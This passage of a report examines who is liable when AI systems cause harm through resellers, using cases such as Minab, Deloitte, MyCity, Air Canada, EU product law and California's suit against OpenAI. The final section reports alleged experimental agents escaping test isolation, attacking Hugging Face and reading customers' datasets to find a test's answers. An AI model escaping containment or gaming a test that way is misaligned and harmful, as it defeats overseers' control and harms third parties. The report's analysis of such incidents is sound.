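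The databases also recorded incidents late, a median of 117 days after the harm began where both dates were known. At that delay, Microsoft would have deleted its copy of the conversation almost three months before the incident was recorded.

### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

The best-known dispute over a model inside someone else's product concerns military use. Palantir's Maven Smart System, built for the Pentagon, reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Neither company is a public reseller, but Anthropic, like a developer whose model reaches students through a university, could not see what people did with the model's answers.

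Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

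The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a French summary of the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Erfan notes that President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in public before the review was complete. Both summaries blame AI for the strike in their headlines, although the investigators named it as only one of several causes.

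Palantir told reporters in September that there was no evidence its software was at fault. By November it was promoting its military products with a new emphasis on protecting civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Iran, according to Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026).

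All three accounts could be true. If Maven correctly processed an old image that showed no school, Palantir could say its software had worked. The investigators could also be right that officers trusted the result too much. And Amodei may really not know, because a developer has no automatic right to inspect a customer's classified records.

The public still does not know which version of Claude was running in Maven, what instructions Palantir had given it, or whether anyone used it for this target. The investigator's last two questions are easier to answer. Officers relied on the target data, and whoever maintained that data could have replaced the old images. The Pentagon's civilian-protection office might also have caught the error if it had kept its staff. Palantir could perhaps have made Maven warn users about old images, but outsiders cannot tell whether it already did.

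Amodei's point that a human decides matters for the law of war, but it is less reassuring as a safeguard. According to Erfan, officers relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours. An officer who has a few minutes to approve a target and sees only the system's summary can't check much. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer described this as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

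Hudson objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring it, after serious civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and publish the result. A university reseller could adopt a modest version of such a rule. After a serious injury, it would preserve every log, suspend the function involved and have someone outside its IT department investigate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

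In the weeks before the war, Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued about who could limit the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military work but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

Amodei gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also argued that AI surveillance could combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

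The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier veto the operations of military commanders, who answer to an elected government. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. The war began the next day, while the Pentagon still had access to Claude.

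Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would clearly have prevented the Minab strike. The strike did not involve surveillance in the United States, and if an officer approved the target, the weapon was not fully autonomous. The two sides were arguing about which uses to permit, but the investigators found failures in how people checked the data for a use both sides permitted.

The Pentagon's argument about elected government is serious, since few people would want a software company to decide which wars a country may fight. But the argument depends on the government answering for what it does, and the Pentagon has not published an account of the strike. Anthropic's position has a different weakness, because the company set conditions for the use of Claude but had no way to check whether the customer met them. A developer that requires human review of exam grades has the same problem with a university's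 exam office.

### Civilian cases in which somebody answered

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report in October, disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

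The tool ran in the department's Azure account and under its licence. OpenAI's model therefore reached Deloitte through Microsoft and the department, and Deloitte used it to write a report for the same department. Deloitte paid because it had signed the report and should have checked the references. The department escaped most of the blame, although it had provided the tool and published the errors without noticing them.

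New York City built its MyCity chatbot on Microsoft's Azure AI services to advise small businesses. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers they could take a share of workers' tips. Both practices are illegal. Then-mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot. The city left it online with stronger warnings, and Microsoft said it was helping to improve the answers.

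Those warnings protected the city more than its users. An employer who followed the chatbot's advice would still owe workers their tips, and could hardly claim that the city hadn't warned them. Users of many resold chat services would probably be in the same position, because the terms tell them to check everything.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had said that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after their flight, but the airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. It saw no reason why the customer, Jake Moffatt, should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Air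 Canada is a private company, but a similar dispute could easily arise at a university.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't involve a reseller. But its reasoning suggests that a university is responsible for what its chatbot says about the university's own rules. If the chatbot misstates an application deadline, the applicant will reasonably treat the answer as the university's. The argument is weaker for a general chat service, where a student who asks about medicine has less reason to think the university has checked the answer.

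### Negligence and the special position of public bodies

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that somebody owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain why a developer or deployer can't defend itself simply by saying that its AI behaved unpredictably. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Companies know that models sometimes give false medical advice, so the injury in the student's case was foreseeable even if nobody expected that particular answer.

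Besides showing that the harm was foreseeable, the student has to identify a precaution that one of the parties should have taken. Suppose three students had already complained to the computing centre about wrong answers on drug combinations. The centre could have added a warning within a day, and its failure to do so would be strong evidence of negligence. If the injured student was the first to encounter the problem, the centre could argue that it had no reason to treat medicine differently from any other subject.

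Technical systems can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal attribution gap". They propose a register that would tie each agent to an identified legal person. This would help when several organisations' agents act together. It would be less useful to the student, who already knows the names of all four organisations but not which of them made the mistake.

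Public bodies have special rules on liability, and these vary considerably:

- In Norway, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, and this includes public employers such as the University of Oslo.
- In Germany, the public body answers for an official's negligence in place of the official. If the official was merely negligent, the injured person generally has to claim first from anyone else who is liable. A German state university could therefore point the student towards the computing centre or the companies. A centre that is a limited company, as GWDG is, would probably fall under the ordinary rules.
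- In the United States, people can sue a state university only as far as the state allows. At California State University, an injured student normally has to file a claim with the university within six months before going to court.
- The US government allows many negligence claims against itself but excludes those that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. This blocks the obvious route for the families in Minab. US courts have also dismissed some claims against contractors that worked closely with the military in combat.

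In a resale chain, the German rule could send the student away from the organisation they know best and towards companies they have no contract with. Those companies hold most of the evidence and can afford more lawyers.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless, which is the hardest part of a negligence claim. The directive applies to products that enter the market or first come into use after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Norway has to adopt it separately.

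The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. The student with the stomach bleed could claim under it, but an applicant who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer could not.

Several organisations may be liable. One is the manufacturer, meaning whoever made the product or presents itself as the maker, which would include the computing centre. OpenAI could also be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the whole service defective. Distributors are liable only if the injured person can't find a responsible party in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A public reseller that passes on somebody else's product can therefore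 usually avoid liability by naming either one within that month.

The directive applies only to commercial activity, which can include supplying a product for free. A computing centre that only shares costs could therefore argue, as under the AI Act, that its activity is not commercial.

#### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

Defendants will probably argue that the directive covers software but not information. Its introductory text excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for hours when it should have written minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction.

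OpenAI and the computing centre could compare a chatbot's answer with that article, but a newspaper prints what its author wrote, whereas a chat system produces an answer each time someone asks. If its answers are not part of how the product performs, the directive's inclusion of AI systems would mean little for chatbots. Neither side can be confident until a court decides this point, so the student would be wise to argue also that the safety measures were defective, which doesn't depend on treating the answer as a product. For example, the service may have recognised a question about medicines and given no warning.

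Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7(2), they consider reasonably foreseeable use and, as Blycha and colleagues point out, a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A rule that students may use the service only for their studies would therefore not settle whether the service is defective, because students can be expected to ask chatbots about their health.

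The directive also lets a court order a defendant to disclose the evidence it has, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Resellers therefore have a good reason to preserve their logs, which might show that the model answered correctly and the student misread the answer.

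Under the directive, clauses that exclude liability, such as "as is", have no effect against an injured person. If several parties are liable, the student can claim the full amount from any of them. For example, if a court finds both the centre and OpenAI liable for a €40,000 loss, the student can collect all of it from the centre. The centre then has to pursue OpenAI, with which it may have no contract. A court can reduce the award if the student ignored a clear warning.

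Which law applies also depends on the date of the service. A chat service from 2023 stays under the older 1985 rules, which do not clearly cover software. A substantial change can turn it into a new product, but nobody yet knows whether replacing the model is enough. The version number in the gateway's log could therefore determine which law applies.

#### The student's claims compared

| Defendant | Negligence | Defective product |
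|---|---|---|
| University | Possible if it recommended the service for health questions or ignored warnings; the student may have to claim elsewhere first | Unlikely, because it neither built the service nor put its name on it |
| Computing centre | Good if it weakened the safeguards or ignored earlier complaints | The best claim, if the centre acts commercially and the court accepts that there was a defect |
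| Microsoft | Weak unless its filters or hosting failed | Only if the part it supplied was defective |
| OpenAI | Possible if it knew of the fault and neither corrected it nor warned anyone | Possible if the model itself was defective |

The computing centre is the most exposed to liability of the four, although it had little influence over how the model answers medical questions. It should check that its insurance covers injuries caused by its software. It could also reduce the risk by warning users about medical questions and directing them to a pharmacist.

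If the university built a health assistant on the service and gave it the university's name, the university might also be a manufacturer. Suppliers further up the chain can also face discrimination claims directly. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent.

### California's case against OpenAI

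An injured student has to find the evidence with limited money and can't demand documents before going to court, but a state attorney general has more power. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days.

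The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading customers and the public about its precautions. It rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI chose to test these models in an environment with known flaws. A negligence claimant would use the same reasoning about foreseeable harm.

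The attorney general has struggled to get information about the tests, even though responsibility should be easy to trace because no cloud host or reseller took part. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state government can't easily get these records, a college should not count on the developer to supply them after an accident.

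OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. It promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably referring only to its own customers. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its own customers' datasets while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

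California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Neither requires a contract between the state and OpenAI. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement. The orders would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

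A ruling against OpenAI could help later claimants show what reasonable safeguards look like, but its relevance would be limited because the case is about unreleased models in OpenAI's own tests, while a resold chat service uses released models with their safeguards in place. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta set out the case again in a newsletter on 22 November and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. As of early December, these are still allegations, with no reported ruling.
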